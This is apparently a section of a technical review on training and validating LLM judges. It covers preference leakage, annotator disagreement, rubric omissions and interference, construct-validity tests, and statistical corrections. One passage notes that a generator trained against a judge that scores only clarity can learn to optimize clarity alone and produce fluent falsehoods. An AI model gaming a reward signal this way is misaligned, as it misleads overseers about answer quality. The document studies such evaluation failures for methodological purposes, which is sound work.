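AI labels can also cause preference leakage, in which a judge favours a generator because the two are related. This can happen when the generator learned from text that the judge model wrote, or when a third model supplied training data for both. If GPT-4 labelled the judge's training data and wrote the generator's, for example, the judge may reward the generator for sounding like GPT-4. The generator's score then rises without any improvement in its answers, and a test set labelled by GPT-4 won't reveal this bias.

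To measure this, a team could train two judges from the same base model, one on labels from model A and the other on labels from model B. Both judges would then compare answers from a generator trained on A's text with answers from one trained on B's. If the first judge picked the A-trained generator in 60% of comparisons and the second in 45%, the 15-point gap would come from the labels, because the judges compared the same answers and differed only in the labels they were trained on.

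Prompted judges sometimes favour answers from their own model family even without any such training. In the Rwandan study, Gemini's odds of giving a higher score were 1.66 times as high for answers from its own family, and GPT-5's were 1.23 times as high. GPT-OSS showed no clear preference, and MedGemma tended to score its own family lower, with an odds ratio of 0.79.

The clinicians had the largest ratio, at 2.65 in favour of answers written by other clinicians. This is surprising because an earlier paper on the same project, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* (2026), reports that evaluators seemed to prefer the models' structured, comprehensive answers to the clinicians' brief ones. Both findings could be true if the ratio adjusts for length or measures clinicians against the AI judges. The clinicians' preference may also be partly justified,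 since local clinicians know which drugs and equipment a health worker in Rwanda can get. A judge trained on their scores would learn the preference whether or not it is justified.

### When more than one score is defensible

The formula at the start of this section assumes that each answer has one true quality, $q_i$, but a rubric allows more than one score for some answers. Researchers call this rating indeterminacy. For example, the library answer that leaves out photo identification could reasonably score 0 or −1 for completeness.

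Suppose five annotators score a response, and three choose 0 while two choose −1. A majority vote records 0, exactly as if all five had agreed. The average is −0.4, which isn't on the scale. That average could also come from four scores of 0 and one of −2, where a single annotator thinks the response is seriously misleading. Removing the scores furthest from the rest, as HelpSteer3-Preference did, would discard the −2.

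The alternative is to train the judge to predict how the scores are distributed. If $p_k$ is the share of annotators who gave score $k$ and $\pi_k$ is the judge's probability for it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k p_k \log \pi_k$$

For the library answer, this loss is lowest when the judge gives 0 a probability of 0.6 and −1 a probability of 0.4, which lets a team see that the answer is a close call. Training on the majority vote would instead push the judge towards complete certainty about 0.

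Five people's scores give only a rough estimate of a distribution. If 60% of all annotators would choose 0, the share who choose it in a group of five typically varies by about 22 percentage points either way. The judge can learn from many similar answers with a few scores each, so it doesn't need an accurate distribution for every answer. Wang and Lee's dataset allows this because it keeps both annotators' scores separate, and LLM-Rubric goes further by predicting each annotator's scores.

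Even a full set of scores may not show what annotators think. Suppose ten people score the library answer and split evenly between 0 and −1. Five may be sure that only 0 is right and five that only −1 is, or all ten may think both scores are fine and have picked one at random. The first case is a dispute about what the rubric means, which a clearer rule could settle. In the second, the judge would be right to give either score. If the form let annotators tick every score they consider defensible, the team could tell the two cases apart and count the judge as right whenever it gives one of those scores.

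Some disagreement between annotators isn't worth keeping, because it comes from individual annotators being inconsistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often a verdict on two answers changes when their order is reversed. For human evaluators on complex tasks, the rate reached about one pair in three. A distribution built from a single verdict per person mixes this inconsistency with real differences of opinion. Having some annotators score the same answers twice, a few weeks apart, would show how much of each there is.

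Because human labels are unreliable, Feng and colleagues test judges without them. They check whether a judge gives the same verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped, and whether its preferences avoid cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. These checks are useful, but they can't detect a shared bias, since a judge that always picks the longer answer would pass both.

Training the judge to predict the distribution of annotators' scores doesn't remove biases the annotators share. If all five annotators give long answers an extra half point, the whole distribution shifts up by half a point, and the judge learns the inflated scores.

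### Whose judgement counts?

A judge trained on human scores learns the standards of the people who gave them. Williams and colleagues wanted scores that would represent frontline medicine in Rwanda, so they recruited six general practitioners with three to five years of experience from one district hospital. The practitioners scored answers written by five language models and by other local clinicians, rating each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria.

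The researchers counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on four of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two (the paper's discussion says one), Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was too generous on eight criteria and GPT-5 too harsh on eight.

A weighted combination of Claude, Gemini and MedGemma matched on five criteria. That result is probably optimistic because the researchers tested the combination on the same clinicians' scores they had used to choose its weights. A plain average of all five judges matched on only one criterion.

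Equivalence here concerns only average scores, so a judge could pass by giving 2 where the clinicians gave 4 and 4 where they gave 2. On individual answers, the average weighted kappa was 0.22 between a model and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two models. The models agreed much more with one another than with the clinicians, as they would if they shared a bias, but these figures alone can't show which side is biased.

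The clearest example is the criterion on demographic bias, where virtually every model gave virtually every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians found problems in some of them. Adding more models to the panel couldn't help, because they missed the same problems. A team that checked its judge only against other models would have concluded that the answers were free of bias.

Language also changed the results. When the judges assessed answers in Kinyarwanda instead of English, MedGemma's average distance from the clinicians' scores grew by 0.24 points and GPT-5's by 0.12, while GPT-OSS's shrank by 0.13. A judge checked in English therefore needs to be checked again before it scores the same material in another language.

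The clinicians' scores can't be treated as ground truth either. Two clinicians scored each answer separately, then discussed any scores more than a point apart to try to close the gap. The researchers removed the 18 cases that stayed unresolved and did not record how the scores changed. Some of the original disagreement may have been defensible, and a more confident doctor may have persuaded a more accurate one. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model might differ from the clinicians because it is closer to the right answer, and that medicine often has no agreed standard for deciding which is right.

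The judges in the study were not trained on the clinicians' scores, so the results show how far general-purpose models are from this group's standards, not how close a trained judge could get. The dataset is public and has several times as many scored answers as Wang and Lee used, so someone could try training a judge on it. It might learn to notice demographic bias, which prompting did not achieve. But it would also learn six doctors' preference for answers by their colleagues, and testing it on the same doctors' scores would count that preference as accuracy.

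## How do the rubric's biases reach the judge?

If a rubric omits something important, annotators who follow the rubric will ignore it in their scores. The rubric's wording and examples can also steer what annotators look for. Both problems reach a trained judge through the labels it is trained on. A judge that is given the rubric can also respond to the text of a criterion, or to the other criteria beside it, instead of to the answer. Nearly all the evidence for this last problem comes from prompted judges. In one recent test, clearer wording made prompted judges agree more with one another, but it did not make them agree more with people.

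### A rubric that doesn't mention truth

Suppose a team scores answers about the library for clarity and completeness but not for accuracy. Each score runs from −2 to 2. As before, visitors must book a day ahead. A smooth but false answer reads, "You don't need to book. Just come on any weekday between nine and five with photo identification." A clumsy but true one reads, "Weekdays, nine to five, is when it opens, photo identification being needed, and a booking, which has to be the day before."

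| Answer | Clarity | Completeness | Total | Accuracy | Total with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth but false | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Clumsy but true | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both answers cover the opening hours, booking and identification, so both get full marks for completeness. The false answer scores two points higher overall, although the library will turn away anyone who follows it. Adding an accuracy criterion puts the correct answer ahead.

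The annotators in this example made no mistakes, so training them better would not help. As with a bias that annotators share, they could agree perfectly, and a test set scored with the same rubric would count the judge's preference for the false answer as correct.

In practice, the scores may partly reflect whether an answer is true. Hosking and colleagues found that people who think an answer is bad tend to mark it down on unrelated criteria too. But this happens only when an annotator notices a factual error, and it makes the completeness scores harder to interpret.

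The omission can also stay hidden for a long time if clear answers are usually true, because a judge that scores only clarity will then seem to score truth as well. The problem appears when a new generator produces clear falsehoods, or when a team uses the judge as a reward and the generator learns to optimize for clarity alone.

A team can look for omissions by asking a few experts to choose the better of two answers without seeing the rubric. If the experts often choose the answer with the lower rubric total, they are probably using a criterion the rubric lacks.

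### Examples that steer the annotators

Annotators learn a task from its examples as well as its rules, and they may copy features of the examples that nobody meant as requirements. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied this "instruction bias" in 14 English datasets that test language understanding. The annotators wrote questions and did not score answers.

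For each dataset, the researchers found the most common word pattern among the examples in the instructions, then searched for it in the questions people had written. On average, 73% of the instruction examples and about 61% of the collected questions contained the pattern. In Quoref, a test of whether a model can identify who or what a passage refers to, 36% of the examples, 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions asked for a name with wording such as "What is the name". In the part of MC-TACO about event duration, all three examples and 88% of the test questions used "how long".

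This overlap doesn't prove that the examples caused the pattern, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore collected new questions from ten participants, using instructions with and without examples. Without examples, 38% of the duration questions used "how long", compared with 68% with examples. For Quoref, the name pattern rose from 8% to 32%. The examples seem to have had a large effect, though many people would have written "how long" anyway.

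When the test set contains the same pattern, a model can score well without learning the wider task. The researchers trained models first on only the questions with the pattern, then on all the questions. The table gives average F1 scores (out of 100) for the six datasets on which they tested both sizes of T5, an older language model.

| Model | Training questions | Test questions with the pattern | Test questions without it |
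|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | Only those with the pattern | 52.6 | 44.0 |
| T5-large | Only those with the pattern | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| T5-base | All | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| T5-large | All | 54.8 | 53.4 |

Both models did worse on questions without the pattern, and the gap was larger for the smaller model. Training on all the questions narrowed the gap for both. The most extreme result came from a different model on a seventh dataset, DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers. Trained only on questions with the pattern, it scored 75.7 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. Trained on all the questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9. That model's low score on questions without the pattern therefore came from the lack of such questions in its training data, not from their difficulty.

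People who only score answers can't pass on a phrase in this way, because they don't write the text that the judge reads. The more likely danger is that the rubric's examples influence which errors they look for. If a rubric illustrates its accuracy criterion only with wrong opening hours, annotators may check times carefully and miss an invented booking rule. The study didn't test this, but a team could by giving two groups the same rubric with different examples and having both score the same answers.

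Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each annotator a different random sample from a growing pool of examples. This should help with scoring too, because errors caused by different examples would partly cancel out in the average score.

### Predicting the verdict from the criterion

A judge can also react to the wording of a criterion instead of to the answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this in Qwen2.5-7B, a prompted open-weight judge. The judge decided whether answers from four models met the clinician-written criteria in HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict the judge's yes or no from the criterion alone.

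On criteria held out of training, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Its raw accuracy is less impressive. On answers from Gemma, it scored 82.6%, while always predicting the judge's more common verdict would have scored 89.4%. The exact percentages may be unreliable because the paper's figures for accuracy, precision and recall are inconsistent under the usual definitions. Still, the classifier also beat chance on ResearchRubrics, a set of criteria for research reports.

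Some wording was associated with particular verdicts. Criteria containing "fail", "pass" or "not" were more likely to get a "no", as were longer criteria.

However, a perfect judge's verdicts would also be partly predictable from the criteria alone, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose nine answers in ten advise the patient to see a doctor, but only one in ten gives the correct starting dose of a drug. A classifier that always predicts "yes" for the first criterion and "no" for the second will match 90% of a perfect judge's verdicts without reading any answers.

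A fairer test would be to train the same kind of classifier on physicians' verdicts, which HealthBench includes for some answers. If the criterion predicted the judge's verdicts much better than it predicted the physicians', that would be evidence that the judge relies too much on the criterion's wording.

### Reversing the answer or the criterion

Because difficulty could explain their result, Bagaria and colleagues also tested whether the judge changed its verdict when it should. They had another model write two answers for each of about 500 conversations, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. They inspected the pairs by hand, then had the judge assess each answer separately.

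| Result | Pairs | Share | Expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts right | 186 | 37.7% | 25% |
| Same verdict for both answers | 219 | 44.4% | 50% |
| Both verdicts wrong | 88 | 17.8% | 25% |

(The paper gives 39.6% for the middle row, but its own counts make it 44.4%.)

The judge performed poorly, getting only 60% of individual answers right. But these results are weak evidence that the criterion's wording determined its verdicts. If it had, the judge would have given both answers in a pair the same verdict more often than chance. Its verdicts matched in 44% of pairs, slightly below the roughly 48% expected by chance, given how often it gave each kind of answer a "yes".

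The researchers also kept the answer fixed and had a model rewrite the criterion to mean the opposite. The judge's verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's. In 82.4% of the Gemma cases, the judge decided that the answer met neither the criterion nor its opposite.

A judge can be right to mark both a criterion and its reversal as unmet. An answer that never mentions doctors meets neither "recommends seeing a doctor" nor "advises against seeing a doctor". The researchers checked that the rewritten criteria reversed the meaning, but this doesn't ensure that an answer meets one of the two. A stricter test would use pairs in which exactly one criterion must be true, such as "mentions a doctor" and "does not mention a doctor".

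All of these results come from one small prompted judge. Huang and colleagues' tests suggest that trained judges can have a similar problem, since adapting the prompt to a new criterion made little difference to Auto-J and Prometheus on most tasks. Training could also worsen the problem. If nearly all the human labels for a criterion are "no", a judge can lower its training loss by learning to answer "no" whenever it sees that criterion.

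The simplest protection is to include similar numbers of answers that meet and fail each criterion, so that the criterion alone doesn't predict the label. A team can then test the trained judge by replacing each answer with an unrelated one. If the judge's verdicts still match the original labels well above chance, it has learned to predict labels partly from the criteria instead of the answers.

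### Criteria that interfere with one another

It is cheaper to have a judge score a whole checklist at once than to run it separately for each criterion. But *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that the verdict on one criterion often changes with the others in the list. The paper calls this rubric interference. Without it, a judge $\mathcal{M}$ would satisfy

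$$\mathcal{M}(c,R)[r] = \mathcal{M}(c,R')[r]$$

for any two lists $R$ and $R'$ that contain the criterion $r$, where $c$ is the conversation. The library answer's accuracy score, for example, should be the same whether the judge scores accuracy alone or alongside conciseness.

The researchers tested for interference by comparing a criterion scored alone with the same criterion scored in the full list, comparing shorter lists with longer ones, changing the order of the criteria, and adding criteria from unrelated conversations. They used three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, first as prompted judges.

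On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict for 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them alone or in the full list. All the verdicts matched for only 36% of answers, mostly because of the length of the lists. If each of ten verdicts independently has an 88.7% chance of matching, all ten will match about 30% of the time.

Interference was greater on ResearchQA, where judges score answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4 on each criterion. As the list grew from two criteria to eight, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 to 0.36 points. When the researchers also changed the order of the criteria, Qwen3-14B kept all its scores the same for only 26% of answers.

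Their remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), trains the judge to write the same analysis for a criterion in a list as it would for that criterion alone:

1. The judge assesses the whole checklist and writes an analysis for each criterion.
2. A slowly updated copy of the judge reads each analysis with only the relevant criterion in view and gives its own probabilities for each token.
3. Training moves the judge's probabilities towards the copy's.
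4. A second loss keeps the verdicts and formatting close to what the copy produces with the full list, so that the output stays usable.

Training also shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds irrelevant ones. The table shows how often a judge's separate and joint verdicts matched before and after this training.

| Judge | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after | ResearchQA, before | ResearchQA, after |
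|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 87.4% | 77.4% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 90.3% | 76.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 88.1% | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 83.0% | 71.1% | 85.3% |

SARA clearly made most of the judges more consistent, but it uses no human labels, so it can't correct a mistake that a judge makes in both settings. The researchers checked quality only against GPT-4.1's verdicts on HealthBench. They say agreement with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, but for Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts it fell from 77.3% to 73.1%.

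One possible reason is that scoring each criterion separately isn't always more accurate. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of joint verdicts but only 72.9% of separate ones, and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Seeing the other criteria may sometimes give a judge useful context. A team with human labels should therefore check which method matches those labels better before training the judge to imitate either method.

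SARA shows that training can reduce interference, but no one in these studies measured interference in a judge trained on human scores. Wang and Lee's judge would be a good one to test because it returns six scores in a row, and each score can depend on the ones before it. The team could test the judge by changing the order of its criteria, and check the annotators for a similar effect by having some of them score only one criterion each.

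### Clearer wording and better agreement

Judges may disagree because a rubric is ambiguous. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether a team could fix this by rewriting the unclear parts, without collecting new human labels. Their panel had five prompted judges: three Claude models and one small model each from OpenAI and Google.

An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into smaller criteria where necessary. The judges applied these to a sample of texts, and the editor then rewrote the criteria the judges disagreed on most, adding examples when suitable ones existed. As a control, the editor rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way. The researchers used human labels only to measure the results.

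The table reports agreement among judges as Krippendorff's alpha. The statistic for agreement with people differs by dataset, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Dataset | Among judges, original | Among judges, clarified | With people, original | With people, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| HealthBench | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.681 | 0.659 |
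| USR (dialogue) | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.730 | 0.735 |

On SummEval, the judges agreed more with one another after the edits to the disputed criteria. Rewriting the control criteria had almost no effect on their agreement, so targeting the disputed ones evidently mattered. But the judges' agreement with the human experts didn't detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the researchers' standard for an effect.

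This is probably because the editor can remove an ambiguity without knowing how people would have resolved it. For the library answer that omits photo identification, the editor might specify that identification is a "supporting detail". All five judges would then give 0 for completeness, and their agreement would rise. But if the annotators considered the omission a serious gap and gave −1, the clearer rubric would have made all five judges wrong.

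Han and Kim recommend using disagreements between judges to find unclear criteria, then using a few human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. This seems sensible, although their study didn't test the second step.

Rewriting the rubric doesn't change what a trained judge learned from the old scores. As with criteria drift, the team would need to relabel the affected answers and then retrain the judge.

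Some errors also have little to do with how people interpret a rubric. An answer meets one HealthBench criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary test, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer had asked for more information and therefore failed, then marked the criterion as met. Rewording a criterion to avoid the negative could prevent that mistake.

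### Rubrics written by people and by models

A team can also have a model write the rubric. RubricBench, a benchmark for rubric-based judging, found that human-written rubrics worked better than model-written ones. Han and Kim cite a related finding from ResearchRubrics that agreement with people fell when a language model elaborated on human criteria.

Light editing seems less risky. In Han and Kim's study, the editor also rewrote each original rubric once without seeing any information about disagreements or being allowed to add new concepts. Agreement with people barely changed on any of the three datasets. A model can probably be trusted to reword criteria more often than to choose them, because choosing them requires knowing what people care about.

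Systems like Rubric-ARM reward a rubric writer when its criteria lead to the labelled verdict, so the rubric can pick up annotators' biases. If annotators tended to prefer longer answers, criteria that favour length would earn rewards, and the finished rubric could make the bias look like a deliberate standard.

### Locking the rubric and matching human scores

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines several remedies in a system called RULERS, which leaves the judge's weights unchanged and works in three stages.

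First, a language model turns the human rubric into a checklist, which the system locks so that the judge uses the same one for every text. The judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), and cites evidence from the text. A program checks the evidence where possible, for example by confirming that a quotation appears in the text.

Finally, the system uses 200 human-scored examples to convert the checklist results into scores on the human scale. A regression combines the results into a number $z$, which the system converts with

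$$\hat{y} = F_Y^{-1}\big(F_Z(z)\big)$$

$F_Z(z)$ is the share of the 200 examples with a combined result no higher than $z$, and $F_Y^{-1}$ gives the human score at the same rank. If a text's result is at the 70th percentile and the human score at that percentile is 4, the text gets a 4. This corrects a judge that is generally too strict or too generous.

The table shows agreement with human scores, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. CheckEval is an earlier method that also turns a rubric into a checklist.

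| Task | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, calibrated | CheckEval, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 |
| Essays by learners of English (DREsS) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.529 |
| Text written from structured data (WebNLG) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 |

In the paper's main comparison, only RULERS benefits from human scores. The calibrated columns are fairer, and in them RULERS still has a large lead on both sets of essays. Its leads on the other two tasks are small enough to be due to chance.

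Even the calibrated comparison slightly favours RULERS, because its regression receives several scores for each text, while the other methods supply only a final score. Hashemi and colleagues found that such extra scores accounted for most of the improvement in LLM-Rubric. When Hong and colleagues removed locking, evidence or the final score conversion from RULERS, its agreement with people fell by about 0.02 to 0.11 across all four tasks, but many of these drops were small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

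RULERS also worked well on the student essays with a small open-weight judge, Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.683, close to the 0.712 it reached with GPT-4o. On summaries it scored only 0.206, less than CheckEval's 0.259 without calibration. This kind of calibration seems worth trying before training a judge if a team has only a few hundred human scores.

None of this repairs a rubric with a missing criterion, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. If the library rubric doesn't mention accuracy, RULERS will lock the rubric with that omission. Its evidence check will confirm that the answer contains the words "You don't need to book", but not that they are true. The 200 human scores won't help either if the annotators used the same rubric.

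### Does the score measure what it claims to?

A score has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid judge must pass two tests. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, and should change when an edit does. They measure these as

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \quad \text{for edits that should not matter}$$

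$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \quad \text{for edits that should}$$

where $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on a text and $Tx$ is the edited text. A judge that gives every answer the same score has a perfect $S$ of 1 but an $R$ of 0. Tests that only change length or formatting would make it look excellent.

The researchers tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened a claim's scope, such as changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others made a claim stronger, such as changing "may improve" to "improves". Harmless edits changed formatting, tone or word order.

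Models wrote the edits, but three people decided whether each one made the claim too strong. A model deciding this might make the same mistakes as the judges. The final test used 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that should not. The researchers dropped two kinds of edit that added supposedly harmless words to a claim, because the annotators disagreed about whether the additions were harmless.

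Seven prompted judges graded the claims. The researchers chose each judge's cut-off to keep $S$ at 0.90 or higher, so the average $S$ of 0.945 is partly a result of that choice. The important finding is that the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that should have affected their verdicts (average $R$ = 0.319). $R$ ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The judges detected wider claims better ($R$ = 0.383) than stronger ones (0.262), and they detected the removal of a hedge such as "may" only 21% of the time. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers miss more factual errors in confident writing. A judge trained on crowdworkers' scores might therefore get this weakness from both its base model and its labels.

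A standard benchmark can miss such problems because a judge may match its labels without assessing the intended quality. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only surface features such as length and punctuation. These matched 67.4% of the human votes in a set from MT-bench and 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench. In RewardBench, choosing the shorter answer matches the label 59.7% of the time. Human votes may partly reflect real differences in quality that correlate with length, but a judge's agreement with them is hard to interpret without comparing it to that of such simple predictors.

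All seven judges in the two-part test were prompted, so it hasn't yet shown how a judge trained on human rubric scores would do, but the test is easy to adapt. A team could copy a correct library answer twice, change "Book a day ahead" to "You don't need to book" in one copy, and make a harmless formatting change in the other. If neither edit changes the accuracy score, the judge is consistent but isn't measuring accuracy. If the rubric has no accuracy criterion, the team can check for the effect of that omission by seeing whether the false answer's total score is as high as the true one's.

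## How much human checking does a trained judge still need?

People need to score a few hundred answers before a team can rely on a trained judge, and more whenever the text it judges changes. Combining the judge's verdicts with these human scores can reduce the number needed, but often by less than half. Passing the hard cases to a second model saves money more than it reduces errors, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

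### Building a test set that can reveal failure

A random split puts the same questions, sources, generators and annotators in both the training and test sets, so a judge can score well by recognizing them. The team should instead reserve some of each for the test set before training.

| Held out | What the judge could otherwise rely on |
|---|---|
| Questions | Remembering the right answer |
| Sources, such as web pages | Remembering the page instead of checking the answer against it |
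| Generators | Having learned that one model usually scores well |
| Annotators | Having learned one person's strictness |

The team also has to split the data before augmenting it. Otherwise, as in Wang and Lee's study, altered copies of the test answers end up in the training set.

Holding out questions, generators and annotators at the same time leaves much less data for training. Suppose a team has 10,000 scored answers, with every combination of question, generator and annotator equally common, and sets aside a fifth of the questions, a fifth of the generators and a fifth of the annotators. Only 0.8³ of the answers, or about 5,120, are then familiar in all three respects and available for training. Another 1,280 are new only in their question, 1,280 only in their generator and 1,280 only in their annotator, while just 80 are new in all three. If the team also keeps a few hundred familiar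 answers out of training, it can compare the judge's performance on them with its performance on each group of 1,280 to see which change makes the judge worse.

Answers to the same question tend to be similarly easy or hard to judge, so seven answers to each of ten questions give less information than one answer to each of 70 questions. If the judge's errors on answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the 70 answers give about as much information as 70 / (1 + 6 × 0.3) = 25 independent ones. The margin of error should account for this, for example by being calculated from resampled whole questions instead of single answers.

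The test set also needs enough bad answers. If a judge catches all n of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. With 30 bad answers, that is 10%. A team can add more bad answers, but the test set's mix of good and bad answers will then no longer match normal use.

Finally, the team should compare the judge with a predictor that never reads the answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) makes this comparison on two public datasets with human scores. On one, HelpSteer2, giving every answer the same fixed scores matched the human label 60.0% of the time, while three prompted judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek matched it 39% to 55% of the time.

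### Can the judge stand in for an annotator?

There is no agreed kappa or accuracy at which a judge can replace a person. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a pass-or-fail procedure called the alt-test. It compares the judge with each annotator by checking which of the two is closer to the other annotators.

1. At least three people and the judge score the same randomly chosen answers. Between 50 and 100 answers are usually enough.
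2. The team leaves out one annotator, $j$. For each answer, it measures how well the judge matches the remaining annotators and how well annotator $j$ does. With categories, the measure is the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label. With a scale, it is the typical distance from their scores.
3. The judge gets a point if it matches at least as well as annotator $j$, and annotator $j$ gets a point for matching at least as well as the judge. In a tie, both get one. Their average points are $\rho_j^f$ for the judge and $\rho_j^h$ for the annotator.
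4. A paired t-test checks whether $\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. The team repeats this for every annotator and corrects for having run several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half the annotators.

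Suppose three annotators give the library answer 0, 0 and −1 for completeness, and the judge gives it 0. When the team leaves out the annotator who chose −1, the judge matches both remaining annotators and wins. When the team leaves out one of the annotators who chose 0, the judge and that annotator each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

The result depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. Suppose that over 100 answers the judge does better than an annotator on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. Then $\rho_j^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.85, so the annotator is slightly better. The gap of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.06. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, the judge still counts as beating the annotator (t = −2.5), but with $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 it doesn't (t = −0.8). Passing therefore means that the judge isn't worse than most annotators by more than $\varepsilon$, not that it is as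 good as they are. When Calderon and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ for four models, nearly all failed below 0.05 and nearly all passed above 0.3.

They ran the test on ten datasets with human labels, using only prompted models. GPT-4o passed on six with no examples in its prompt. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1 and Mistral-7B, could handle eight of the datasets. Llama-3.1 passed on three of those and Mistral-7B on one. These results don't show how a trained judge would do, but the test works the same way for a trained judge. The annotators used in that test should be people who didn't score the judge's training data.

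A judge can pass the test without judging well. In one set of news summaries, people gave 89% a 5 for consistency. Mistral-7B passed on that criterion because it also gave mostly fives, even though its scores across all the criteria had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. The team should test each criterion separately and report a second measure, such as correlation. Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass, so the team should report how well the annotators agreed. If all the annotators share a bias, a judge must share it to match them best.

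A pass also applies only to the kind of text tested. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately, so a judge for five domains with three annotators per domain needs 15 comparisons.

The original test suits projects where the same few people score everything. For projects like HelpSteer2, where different people score different answers, *AltRA-Test* (2026) repeatedly draws several human scores for each answer and replaces one of them with the judge's score. The judge passes if the swap doesn't reduce agreement by more than a set margin. About 100 answers are often enough. Prompted models passed in about half the cases tried.

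### Correcting the judge's pass rate

A judge that can stand in for an annotator may still give a misleading average. Suppose it marks each answer as a pass or a fail. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of bad answers it fails. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge passes a share $q_1$ of the good answers and wrongly passes a share $1 - q_0$ of the bad ones:

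$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, an observed rate of 62% corrects to (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.7, or 60%. The two rates are close here only because the judge's false positives and false negatives nearly cancel.

| True pass rate | Rate the judge reports |
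|---|---|
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 90% | 83% |

The judge scores weak generators too high and strong ones too low, so a 30-point improvement appears as 21 points. If its error rates also differ between two generators, it can rank them in the wrong order.

The correction comes from medical screening, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. Since nobody knows $q_1$ and $q_0$ exactly, the team estimates them from a calibration set, which is a set of answers that both people and the judge have marked. If the judge marks $n$ answers, and the calibration set has $m_1$ good answers and $m_0$ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

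$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term, because the other two depend on how many answers people have marked. The factor in front grows quickly as $q_0 + q_1$ approaches 1, where the judge is only guessing.

In the example above, suppose people mark 200 random answers, of which 120 are good and 80 bad. Even if the judge marks an unlimited number of answers, the corrected rate has a margin of error of ±6.8 points. The pass rate from the 200 human marks alone has the same margin, so the judge doesn't make this estimate more precise.

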